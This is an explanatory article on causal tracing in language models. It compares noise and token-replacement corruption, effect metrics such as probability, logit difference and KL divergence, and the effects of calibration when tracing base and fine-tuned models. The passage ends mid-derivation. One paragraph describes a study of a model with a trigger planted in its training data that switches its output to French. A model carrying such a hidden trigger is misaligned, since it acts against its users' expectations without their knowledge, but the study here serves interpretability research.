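# Comparing causal traces of base and fine-tuned language models: the choice of corruption and of effect metric

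## What is causal tracing, and how is it used to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version?

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal parts of a language model an answer depends on. A researcher corrupts the prompt so that the model no longer gives the answer, restores one piece of the internal state from the run on the original prompt, and measures how far the model recovers the answer. If it recovers most of the way, that piece carried information the answer depends on. Repeating this for every piece produces a map of how much each one restores the answer.

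Researchers also use these maps to study fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained "base" model into, for example, a chat assistant or a model that calls software tools. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and behaviour, but it is hard to tell from the behaviour alone whether the model uses a new internal process or a better version of the old one. An obvious way to investigate is to trace both models and compare the results.

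Causal tracing grew out of causal mediation analysis, a statistical approach that separates a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied this approach to language models by changing "nurse" to "man" in a prompt and measuring which neurons and attention heads carried the effect of the change to the model's choice between "he" and "she". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau et al., 2022) replaced the word swap with random noise, used the method to look for where a model recalls facts, and named it causal tracing.

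"Activation patching" and "interchange intervention" mean much the same thing as "causal tracing", but some writers reserve "causal tracing" for the version that uses noise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise against the name for that reason. In the wider sense, it covers any experiment that restores clean activations in a corrupted run. A comparison of two models needs the wider sense because the type of corruption is one of the things in question.

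### Layers, positions and logits

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module adds information from earlier positions in the prompt, and an MLP module adds the result of processing each position separately. This produces a grid of vectors, one for each layer and token position. These vectors and the modules' outputs are the model's activations.

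From the final vector at the last position the model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(r) = \frac{e^{z_r}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The sum in the denominator is the same for every token, so it drops out when one probability is divided by another:

$$\log \frac{P(r)}{P(r')} = z_r - z_{r'}$$

The difference between two answers' logits depends only on those two logits, but the probability of an answer depends on the logits of every token in the vocabulary.

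### The three runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the procedure with the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", whose correct answer $r$ is "Paris", and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the researcher records the output, which should now favour "Rome".
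3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen place in the grid the researcher overwrites the activation with the one saved from the clean run. Everything downstream of that place then runs as usual.

If the patched run outputs "Paris", restoring the activation was enough to bring the answer back, even though the prompt still names the Colosseum. Usually, patching only partly restores the answer. The patching effect is the score of the patched run minus the score of the corrupted run. The total effect is the score of the clean run minus the score of the corrupted run, which is what a full restoration would recover.

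Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Their discovery was this early site, in the middle layers and on the subject's name. A strong effect just before the output is expected, because the answer has to be present by then.

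Many studies restore several neighbouring layers at once, because restoring one layer's output often has too small an effect to see. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses a window of five layers by default. A peak "at layer 15" then refers to the window centred on that layer.

### Two ways to corrupt the prompt

Gaussian noising keeps the words of the prompt but adds random numbers to the embedding of each key token, here the tokens of "The Eiffel Tower". The researcher draws these numbers from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is three times that of the model's token embeddings. This method needs no second prompt, so it works on any sentence with an identifiable subject.

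Symmetric token replacement swaps the key tokens for the same number of similar tokens, as in the Colosseum example. Keeping the number equal ensures that positions in the two prompts correspond, so the researcher doesn't paste an activation into the wrong place. The corrupted prompt is then an ordinary sentence with its own answer $r'$ ("Rome"), which is the contrast token. Adding noise does not produce a contrast token, so when Zhang and Nanda needed one to score noised runs, they used the $r'$ from the matching replacement.

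Noise also removes much of the embedding's information about the subject, including the fact that it is a landmark, whereas a replacement removes only what distinguishes the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" in a sentence about who leads which country. Tracing will find the components that handle the difference between the two people, but will miss those that would act identically for any political leader. Researchers can therefore choose a replacement that changes only the information they want to study. Replacing the original prompt with "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, while replacing it with its Italian translation changes the language and keeps the landmark.

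### Four ways to measure the effect

Write cl, \* and pt for the clean, corrupted and patched runs. The most direct measure is the change in the probability of the correct answer:

$$P_{pt}(r) - P_*(r)$$

Meng and colleagues used this metric. Hase and colleagues also divide it by the total effect, $P_{cl}(r) - P_*(r)$, so that 0 means no restoration and 1 means full restoration. In one of their examples, about the Space Needle, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so full restoration would raise it by 0.922.

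The second measure scores the correct answer against the contrast token. With $LD = z_r - z_{r'}$, the patching effect in logit difference is

$$LD_{pt} - LD_*$$

and dividing by the total effect gives the third, the normalised logit difference:

$$\frac{LD_{pt} - LD_*}{LD_{cl} - LD_*}$$

This is usually between 0 and 1, but it can fall outside that range. For example, it is negative when an activation pushes the model further from the right answer.

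The fourth uses the whole output distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the clean run,

$$D_{KL}(P_{cl} \,\|\, P) = \sum_j P_{cl}(j) \log \frac{P_{cl}(j)}{P(j)}$$

is zero when a run reproduces the clean output exactly and grows as the two outputs part. Since smaller is better here, the order of subtraction flips, and the patching effect is $D_{KL}(P_{cl} \| P_*) - D_{KL}(P_{cl} \| P_{pt})$.

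To illustrate the differences, suppose "Paris" and "Rome" together have all the probability, and the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run.

| | Logit difference | P("Paris") | KL divergence from clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 4 | 0.982 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | −4 | 0.018 | 3.856 |
| Patched run | 1 | 0.731 | 0.241 |
| Patching effect | 5 | 0.713 | 3.615 |
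| Total effect | 8 | 0.964 | 3.856 |
| Share restored | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

The same patch in the same model thus restores 63%, 74% or 94% of the answer, depending on the column. All three figures are correct, but they measure different quantities, and softmax makes the relationship between their scales nonlinear.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference the most when metrics disagree. They argue that each module adds its output to a running sum and that the logits are close to a linear function of that sum, so a module can easily add 1 to a logit but cannot add a fixed 20 percentage points to a probability. They estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But logit difference rises whether the "Paris" logit goes up or the "Rome" logit goes down, and a patch that only scrambles the corrupted run tends to lower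 the "Rome" logit. Looking at the two logits separately shows which one changed.

### Restoring an answer and breaking one

All the experiments above put clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. This tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer. The reverse experiment, noising, puts corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether the original activation was necessary. Noising doesn't require Gaussian noise, since the corrupted activations can come from another prompt, such as the Colosseum one. Vig and colleagues measured their indirect effect by noising. They kept the nurse sentence and inserted a neuron's activation from the sentence about the man.

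Denoising and noising can find different components. If a component C fires only when both A and B deliver the right signal, denoising misses A and B, because restoring one does nothing while the other is still corrupted. Noising finds both, because breaking either one is enough to lose the answer. If C instead fires when either A or B delivers the signal, denoising finds both and noising finds neither, because the intact one still makes C fire.

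Suppose fine-tuning adds a component B that can do the same job as an existing component A. In a noising experiment, A would seem to have lost its importance, although it does exactly what it did before. A denoising experiment would still detect A's contribution. Researchers have found this kind of redundancy in real models, where "backup" attention heads take over when another head fails.

A second trap is that restoring a late-layer activation can bring back the whole answer even when restoring any one of the earlier components that built it has no effect. This is because the late activation was computed from clean versions of everything that feeds into it. A bright spot on a denoising map therefore marks a place through which enough information passes to restore the answer, but earlier components may have computed that information.

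### Two designs for comparing models

In parallel tracing, the researcher traces the base model and the fine-tuned model separately, with the same prompts, corruption and metric, and then compares the two maps. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did this for two families of open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They paired true statements with false ones ("The city of Paris is in France", "The city of Seattle is in France"), asked each model to label the statement, and measured log(P("TRUE")/P("FALSE")), which is a logit difference. The maps of the base and post-trained models were nearly the same in almost every case, and they concluded that post-training doesn't change where factual knowledge is stored.

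Parallel tracing can show whether the same layers and positions matter in both models, but not whether the vectors there encode the fact in the same way.

Cross-model patching means running both models on the same input and copying activations from one into the other. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as "cross-model activation patching" to explain why fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic made it better at remembering which object is in which box. Llama-7B scored 66% on this task, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%. Some attention heads fetch the object's name, and copying their outputs from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B raised the base model's score to the fine-tuned level. The gain therefore passes through those heads, and the base model can use their fine-tuned outputs.

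There is no corrupted prompt in this design. The base model's own run takes the place of the corrupted one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the effect of a component $c$ as

$$\frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ from fine-tuned}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{fine-tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

averaged over prompts, where $F$ is whatever the researcher measures. It has the same form as the normalised logit difference, with the gap between the models as the denominator. The choice of corruption has gone, but the choice of metric remains. Their own $F$ is the similarity of an internal vector to a direction associated with following instructions, because a single output token is a poor guide to whether a model is following an instruction. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) instead scores the log probability of a whole preferred response minus that of a rejected one.

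Researchers can copy only a small part of a model's activations. To study how models judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text, Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, exchanged activations at chosen positions between training stages of the same model. From the middle layers onward, activations at the positions after the text, where the question is, carried the effect of fine-tuning, and those at the text itself did not. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) copied only certain directions within a vector. One theoretically motivated set of directions raised the base model's accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3%, while a low-dimensional difference between the two models' activations raised it to 73.0%.

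A successful transfer is fairly strong evidence that the two models represent information in the same way at that location. A failed transfer is harder to interpret. The receiving model may lack the later components needed to use the activation, or the two models may encode the same information on different scales. The hybrid of the two networks was also never trained as a whole. Du and colleagues found that activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, while activations from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. They infer that post-training keeps the old representations and adds new ones. The method also cannot show the importance of a component that computes the same vector in both models, because copying that vector changes nothing, however much the answer depends on it.

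Neither design locates the changed weights. An activation can matter because it collects what earlier layers computed, which is why Sun and colleagues transplant weights as well as activations. Hase and colleagues found that tracing was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit to change a fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

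### Why two models are harder than one

The corruption and the metric affect the map even within a single model. But they are the same for every square of the grid, so a researcher who only wants to rank the layers can tolerate much of the distortion. Distortion is a bigger problem when comparing two models, because each model responds to the corruption in its own way and converts logits to probabilities with its own degree of confidence.

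Suppose noise lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.60 to 0.10 in the base model, and from 0.60 to 0.40 in the fine-tuned one. A layer that fully restores the answer in both will score 0.50 in the first and 0.20 in the second. On heat maps with a common colour scale, fine-tuning would appear to have moved the fact out of that layer. Dividing each score by the total effect, which is the drop caused by the noise, corrects this example, but it assumes that the total effect is a sensible basis for scaling in both models.

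The exception in the comparison by Du and colleagues was a fine-tuned Mistral model on negated Spanish translations ("The Spanish word … does not mean …"). The correlation between its map and the base model's was −0.08, against 0.96 or more on the other six datasets. Before any patching, this model already labelled false statements "TRUE" with an average score of 78.05%, so "TRUE" remained the top answer after patching almost any activation, useful or not. Du and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the model's poor performance on that dataset, and they are surely right. If they had tested only that dataset, the result would have looked like strong evidence that fine-tuning relocates knowledge.

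## How much do the corruption and the metric change the result in a single model?

The best-known result in causal tracing, the middle-layer peak that Meng and colleagues found for factual recall, shrinks to between a half and a fifth of its size when the corruption is replacement instead of noise. Zhang and Nanda showed this in what was, to their knowledge, the first systematic test of how much a trace depends on the method. They tested GPT-2, in sizes up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. These are old base models, and later studies add only scattered evidence from newer ones.

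### Factual recall

Replacement needs matched pairs of prompts, so Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs from the prompts of Meng and colleagues, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They used each prompt in a pair once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. In GPT-2 XL, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP modules at a time, at the last token of the subject.

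With noise corruption, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, but with replacement the peak was barely visible, whichever metric was used. The noise peak was 2 to 5 times higher than the replacement peak across the window sizes tested, and GPT-2 large showed the same pattern.

Meng and colleagues had already tested whether their results were fragile, but only by varying the distribution of the noise. Uniform noise and noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings both gave total effects large enough for tracing. These results are reassuring about the choice of distribution, but they can't reveal a problem common to all noise.

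Restoring several layers together also raises the peak. When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP layer at a time, they saw a weak peak or none in the middle layers under every combination of corruption and metric. With the original settings, noise and probability, restoring a window of 3, 5 or 10 layers gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times as high as summing the single-layer effects. They suggest that a restored window keeps corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, or that several layers together perform a step that none can perform alone. Noise may also hide single-layer effects. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaced the noise with a constant chosen to damage the model's predictions as little as possible, and located the relevant components more precisely, sometimes by restoring only one layer.

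Zhang and Nanda then extended the patching to every token position and compared the metrics. They added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the subject's middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The result in the top left cell appears to strongly support Meng and colleagues' claim that the model processes a fact at the last subject token. In the bottom right cell, the middle tokens have a larger effect than the last subject token.

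Softmax probably explains much of the gap between the columns. Suppose again that "Paris" and "Rome" have all the probability and that the logit difference in the corrupted run is −4. A patch that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of "Paris" by 0.10, and a patch that adds 4 raises it by 0.48. Doubling the effect on the logit difference therefore makes the effect on probability nearly five times as large. As a result, a position with a few strong effects scores higher relative to one with many weak effects when the metric is probability, which can reverse their order.

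Noise does not always exaggerate the peak, so researchers cannot simply correct for exaggeration. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda found that replacing the two operands with other random numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper than adding noise to them. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

### Copying the right name

Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small does this well, and Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out which attention heads are involved, so Zhang and Nanda could check their traces against a fairly detailed account of the mechanism. In that account, some early heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and S-inhibition heads use this to make later heads attend less to "John". Name mover heads at the last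 token then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name mover heads make the correct name less likely.

Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either by adding noise to it or by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They restored one head at a time over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. In the table, 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero.

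| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
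| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Most of the heads are the same throughout, and all of them belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. But the effect of head 0.10 has the wrong sign. On clean prompts, this head helps the model by attending from the second "John" to the first and marking the name as repeated. Because it is in the first layer, it reads the noised embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappears.

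All six combinations also miss two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 10.0, although these heads write the answer. The cause is the choice of which token to corrupt. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, five of the six combinations found all three name movers, and the sixth, replacement corruption with the probability metric, found one. However, none of the six still found the S-inhibition heads.

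The name movers provide the best evidence about what noise does inside the model. On clean prompts, their attention to "Mary" averages 0.58. Replacement keeps this pattern but swaps the names. With noise, the attention is split, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Zhang and Nanda read this as a sign that noise has disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. The split alone is weak evidence of disruption, because we would expect it even if noise had only removed the information about which name is repeated.

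Zhang and Nanda's next experiment is more convincing. If the missing information were the only problem, restoring the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine what the name movers do, should fix it. With replacement, restoring them brings the normalised logit difference back to 1.04, slightly more than a full recovery. With noise, it reaches only 0.49, and the name movers' attention doesn't return to normal. The same heads in the same model therefore seem about half as important with noise. They speculate that, with noise, corrupted information also reaches the name movers by other routes, but they call their evidence tentative.

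Two other tasks suggest that strong effects survive a change of corruption or metric much better than moderate ones. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. With logit difference as the metric, replacement detected five heads and noise detected eight, with only three in common. Four of the five heads detected by replacement also appear in earlier, more careful studies of the task, while the noise map was too messy to localise much. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, the noise map was again messy, but every combination of corruption and metric identified the same two heads, 3.0 and 3.6, at the last position. These usually had the largest effects, and an earlier analysis had identified them as the heads that move the answer into place.

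### The floor under probability

The table shows that with replacement, the probability metric misses the negative name mover 11.10 for an arithmetical reason, while both other metrics detect it.

After replacement, the model gives "Mary" an average probability of 0.03. Because a probability can't go below zero, no patch can lower that average by more than 0.03. Across all heads, the mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which puts the threshold for detection at −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it was not detected. To be detected, a head would have to lower the probability from 0.03 to below 0.003, which means lowering the logit of "Mary" by about 2.3 if the other logits don't change. After noise, the probability is still 0.13, so a patch can lower it much further, and the probability metric detects both negative name movers.

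This pitfall gets worse as the corruption gets more thorough. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. They then found neither of the harmful heads using probability, but could still find them using logit difference. KL divergence does not reliably avoid the problem. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", they missed both harmful heads using KL divergence under either corruption, but again found them using logit difference.

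Metrics that divide by a small probability have a related problem. For arithmetic, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues divided the gain in the right answer's probability by that probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the very pronounced peak that this metric gives with replacement, and traced it to the denominator, which is usually tiny and so magnifies the differences between layers. Noise leaves a larger denominator, which magnifies them much less.

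### Choosing a metric

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference because most patching effects are roughly additive in logits. They imagine a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name. Its effect on logit difference is always 1, but with two possible answers, its effect on probability would range from almost 0 to 0.24, and would be largest when the answers are about equally likely. Probability therefore exaggerates effects near that point and suppresses the others, which makes the resulting maps too sharp.

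Their example is a trace of GPT-2 medium on an Eiffel Tower prompt. Around layer 17, logit difference rises modestly, but probability jumps and then levels off near its maximum. The rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15 and doesn't reflect changes at other layers. A researcher looking for "the layer where the model finds the answer" could pick different layers from the same run, depending on the metric.

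Additivity is only approximate, because the model rescales the running sum before it computes the logits and because some components respond to how far ahead an answer already is. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing many metrics, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in logits. Agreement among several metrics is stronger evidence than a result from any single one.

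Zhang and Nanda also prefer logit difference, partly because it removes effects that don't influence the choice between the two answers. A head that raises the logit of every name equally would raise the probability of "Mary", but its effect cancels out of the difference between "Mary" and "John". They advise against probability and consider KL divergence reasonable. They recommend corrupting the prompt by replacing tokens whenever possible, and using noise when there is no similar token or the lengths don't match. They also suggest trying different tokens to corrupt, and patching single layers before trying windows of layers.

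They don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory or inflated, and a higher peak isn't necessarily a false one. Some of the difference between the peaks could come from layers that retrieve what all landmarks have in common. Noise would reveal the effect of these layers, but replacing one landmark with another should miss it. The evidence that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms comes from indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, so this disruption may not explain the whole gap in factual recall.

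The choice of metric doesn't always matter. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch to work through chains of additions and subtractions without writing down the steps. They compared three metrics on the same patching experiment: the logit of the right answer, the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer, and the normalised logit difference. They found no significant difference between the metrics in the path that information took through the model. They chose the logit of the right answer because it still works when the clean and corrupted prompts have the same answer and the logit difference is therefore zero.

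Lin and colleagues' setup favours agreement between the metrics. All three are linear in logits, and they did not test probability. The model had learned one narrow task with fixed-order steps to 100% accuracy, and they patched from corrupted to clean, which starts far from the floor. The result suggests that researchers who use logit metrics need not worry much about which one they choose, and it doesn't conflict with the case against probability.

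### Newer models, and current practice

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, made a similar comparison in Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a trigger in its training data, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the phrase with noise or with common English words such as "the" and "of", restored the last position one layer at a time, and measured recovery as a normalised logit difference between French and English tokens.

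At layers 7, 15 and 31, recovery under the two corruptions agreed to within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3 it was 1% with noise and 47% with English words. Kulumba and colleagues explain that heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to read the rest of the phrase at that stage, and noise has made it unusable. In 6 of 10 test cases the noised model produced repeated characters, fragments of code or HTML tags. Noise still left the model closer to French than the English words did (a median logit difference of −0.9 against −2.4). This made the gap between the clean and corrupted runs narrower with noise, although they had worried that such a broken baseline would widen it and inflate the recovery figures. The large error at layer 3 was therefore an underestimate.

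The two corruptions give similar results in later layers, which supports using noise, but their results differ at layer 3, which shows that dividing by the total effect doesn't always make two corruptions comparable.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push a model's internal vectors away from their natural distribution. Replacement reduces this problem because the corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence. It doesn't remove the problem, because the patched run combines activations from two sentences, and those activations may never occur together naturally.

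Researchers have only partly adopted the recommendations. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how models count letters, uses logits because probability gave a noisy measure of restoration. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) still scores attention heads by the change in the probability of the right answer. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses Gaussian noise at three standard deviations, averaged over 10 draws, and divides by the total effect. In some conditions the noise hardly changes the output, so the total effect is close to zero. The study caps the top and bottom 5% of values to keep them from dominating.

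### From one model to two

Results can differ by a factor of 2 to 5 even without fine-tuning. It is therefore pointless to compare a published noise trace of a base model with a replacement trace of its fine-tuned version, or to compare traces scored with different metrics.

If both traces use the same method, a false difference appears only if that method affects the two models differently. Experiments on one model can't show whether it does, but they can show what would happen if it did. Suppose a harmful head lowers the logit of the right answer by 1 in both models, but the corruption leaves that answer with a probability of 0.13 in the base model and 0.03 in the fine-tuned one. Measured by probability, the head's effect is −0.078 in the base model and −0.019 in the fine-tuned one. With the threshold of −0.027 from the name-copying experiment, the head would count as harmful only in the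 base model, so fine-tuning would seem to have removed a harmful head that hasn't changed. Measured by logit difference, the head's effect is −1 in both models, provided that it doesn't change the logit of the contrast token.

Researchers also can't correct the results afterwards with a single factor. Noise gave the higher peak for facts, the lower peak for addition and about the same peak for multiplication, so they have to measure the size and direction of the error for each task.

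The choice of prompts adds variation even when the method is fixed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each connection between components in GPT-2 small and found that its standard deviation across prompts was about half its mean. They then used fast approximations of patching to select the important connections in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, and repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the prompts. On average, two selections from the same model shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either. The instruction-tuned model was about as unstable as its base. With methods like these, a 56% overlap between a base model and its fine-tuned version would not be evidence of a change, because resampling the prompts produces as much difference within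 one model.

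## Can a change in output calibration alone make two models look different?

A change in output calibration alone can make two models look different if the researcher measures patching effects in probability. Two models can have identical activations on every prompt and still produce different probability maps, only because one is more confident in its answers. Normalised logit difference is unaffected by the simplest change in confidence, which multiplies every logit by the same factor, but it misses some effects. Calibration matters in practice because fine-tuning often changes a model's confidence by a lot.

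### How fine-tuning changes confidence

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers to which it gives a probability of about 0.7, for example, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, compare the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there, and average the gaps:

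$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ of the $N$ predictions. An ECE of 0.1 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured ECE in the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models. They used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and took the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence in that answer. They tested each tuned model twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once with its chat template, which adds the role labels and markers that format a prompt as a conversation.

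| ECE on MMLU | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Mean | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

They report that tuning raises accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points, and that the chat template adds another 2.74 points to ECE. ECE roughly triples. The increase varies widely between models, with ECE rising by 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B and by 32 in Gemma 3 4B, so there is no typical change that a researcher could subtract.

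The template changes a model's confidence without changing its weights. If a researcher traces the base model on plain text and the tuned model inside its template, a difference in confidence between the two maps can come from the template as well as from the training.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed each model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and recorded the probability of "true". This is close to the true-or-false format Du and colleagues used to trace factual knowledge. On plain prompts, tuning raised ECE from 0.027 to 0.074 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.021 to 0.578 in Gemma 3 4B. On average, the models also gave "true" a probability 15.8 percentage points higher when the same answer appeared in the assistant's turn rather than the user's.

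Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found the same overconfidence in several families of open models, whichever instruction-tuning dataset the developers had used. They then tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with and without label smoothing. Ordinary training pushes the model to put all the probability on the correct next token. Label smoothing instead spreads a small part of the target probability equally over every token in the vocabulary. It lowered the calibration error with a negligible effect on accuracy, but it helped the Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters much less than the one with 8 billion.

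So two models can share a base, a training set and nearly the same accuracy, and still differ in confidence because of one term in the training objective. Huang and colleagues also prove that smoothing approximately penalises the gaps between the largest logit and the others, so it acts fairly directly on the size of logit differences. They argue that smoothing leads the model to learn more diverse features, so it may change the model's internals too.

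Researchers can seldom find published measurements of these changes. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3, and found no calibration results in any. Researchers who compare traces will probably have to measure confidence themselves, ideally on the prompts they trace.

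### Calibration error is not a logit scale

Overconfidence suggests that fine-tuning has increased the logits by a common factor. Temperature scaling, a standard remedy, assumes this and divides all the logits by a single number. But the ECE doesn't determine the factor, because ECE depends on accuracy as well as confidence.

Suppose that, on two-option questions, a base model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while its fine-tuned version is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both have an ECE of 0, but the logit difference between the chosen answer and the other grows from 0.4 to 2.2. If a model instead loses some knowledge but stays just as confident, its ECE rises while its logit differences stay the same size.

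Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and that a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence can have an ECE close to 0. A difference in ECE is therefore a good warning that two models may convert logits to probabilities differently. To find the factor, the researcher has to compare the logits.

Fine-tuning could change the logit scale by changing the model's entropy neurons. These are neurons in the last MLP layer that have large output weights but almost no effect on which token has the highest logit. An entropy neuron adds a long vector to the model's final vector, in a direction that barely affects the logits. The final normalisation layer then rescales the result to a standard size, which shrinks the parts that do determine the logits. The logits therefore move closer together, and the model becomes less confident.

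Du and colleagues tested whether these neurons explain the confidence gap between base and post-trained models. From the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights, they picked the ten with the lowest value of

$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \text{Var}\left(\frac{W_U\, w}{\|W_U\|\,\|w\|}\right)$$

where $w$ is the neuron's vector of output weights, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits, and $\|W_U\|$ is taken row by row, one row per token. A low variance means that the neuron moves the logits of all tokens by similar amounts. In five pairs of models from the Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Mistral families, the base and post-trained versions shared between 8 and 10 of the ten neurons. The weights of the shared neurons also had nearly the same properties, and Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the confidence gap.

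That conclusion is a little too strong. Their comparison of weights makes it unlikely that post-training replaced the entropy neurons or rewired their outputs. But they didn't compare activations, and the same neurons could fire more strongly or weakly after post-training, which would also change the model's confidence. The cause of the gap therefore remains unknown.

### The same activations with larger logits

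A researcher could make a "fine-tuned" version of a base model by multiplying $W_U$ by a positive constant $b$ and changing nothing else, which multiplies all of the logits by $b$. On every prompt and in every patched run, the two models then have the same activations before $W_U$ and the same top answer, so any difference between their maps must come from the measurement.

The new logit difference is $b \cdot LD$, so the raw patching effect grows by a factor of $b$. In the normalised version the factor cancels:

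$$\frac{b\,LD_{pt} - b\,LD_*}{b\,LD_{cl} - b\,LD_*} = \frac{LD_{pt} - LD_*}{LD_{cl} - LD_*}$$

In probability, nothing cancels. If $r$ and $r'$ have all the probability between them, the effect is

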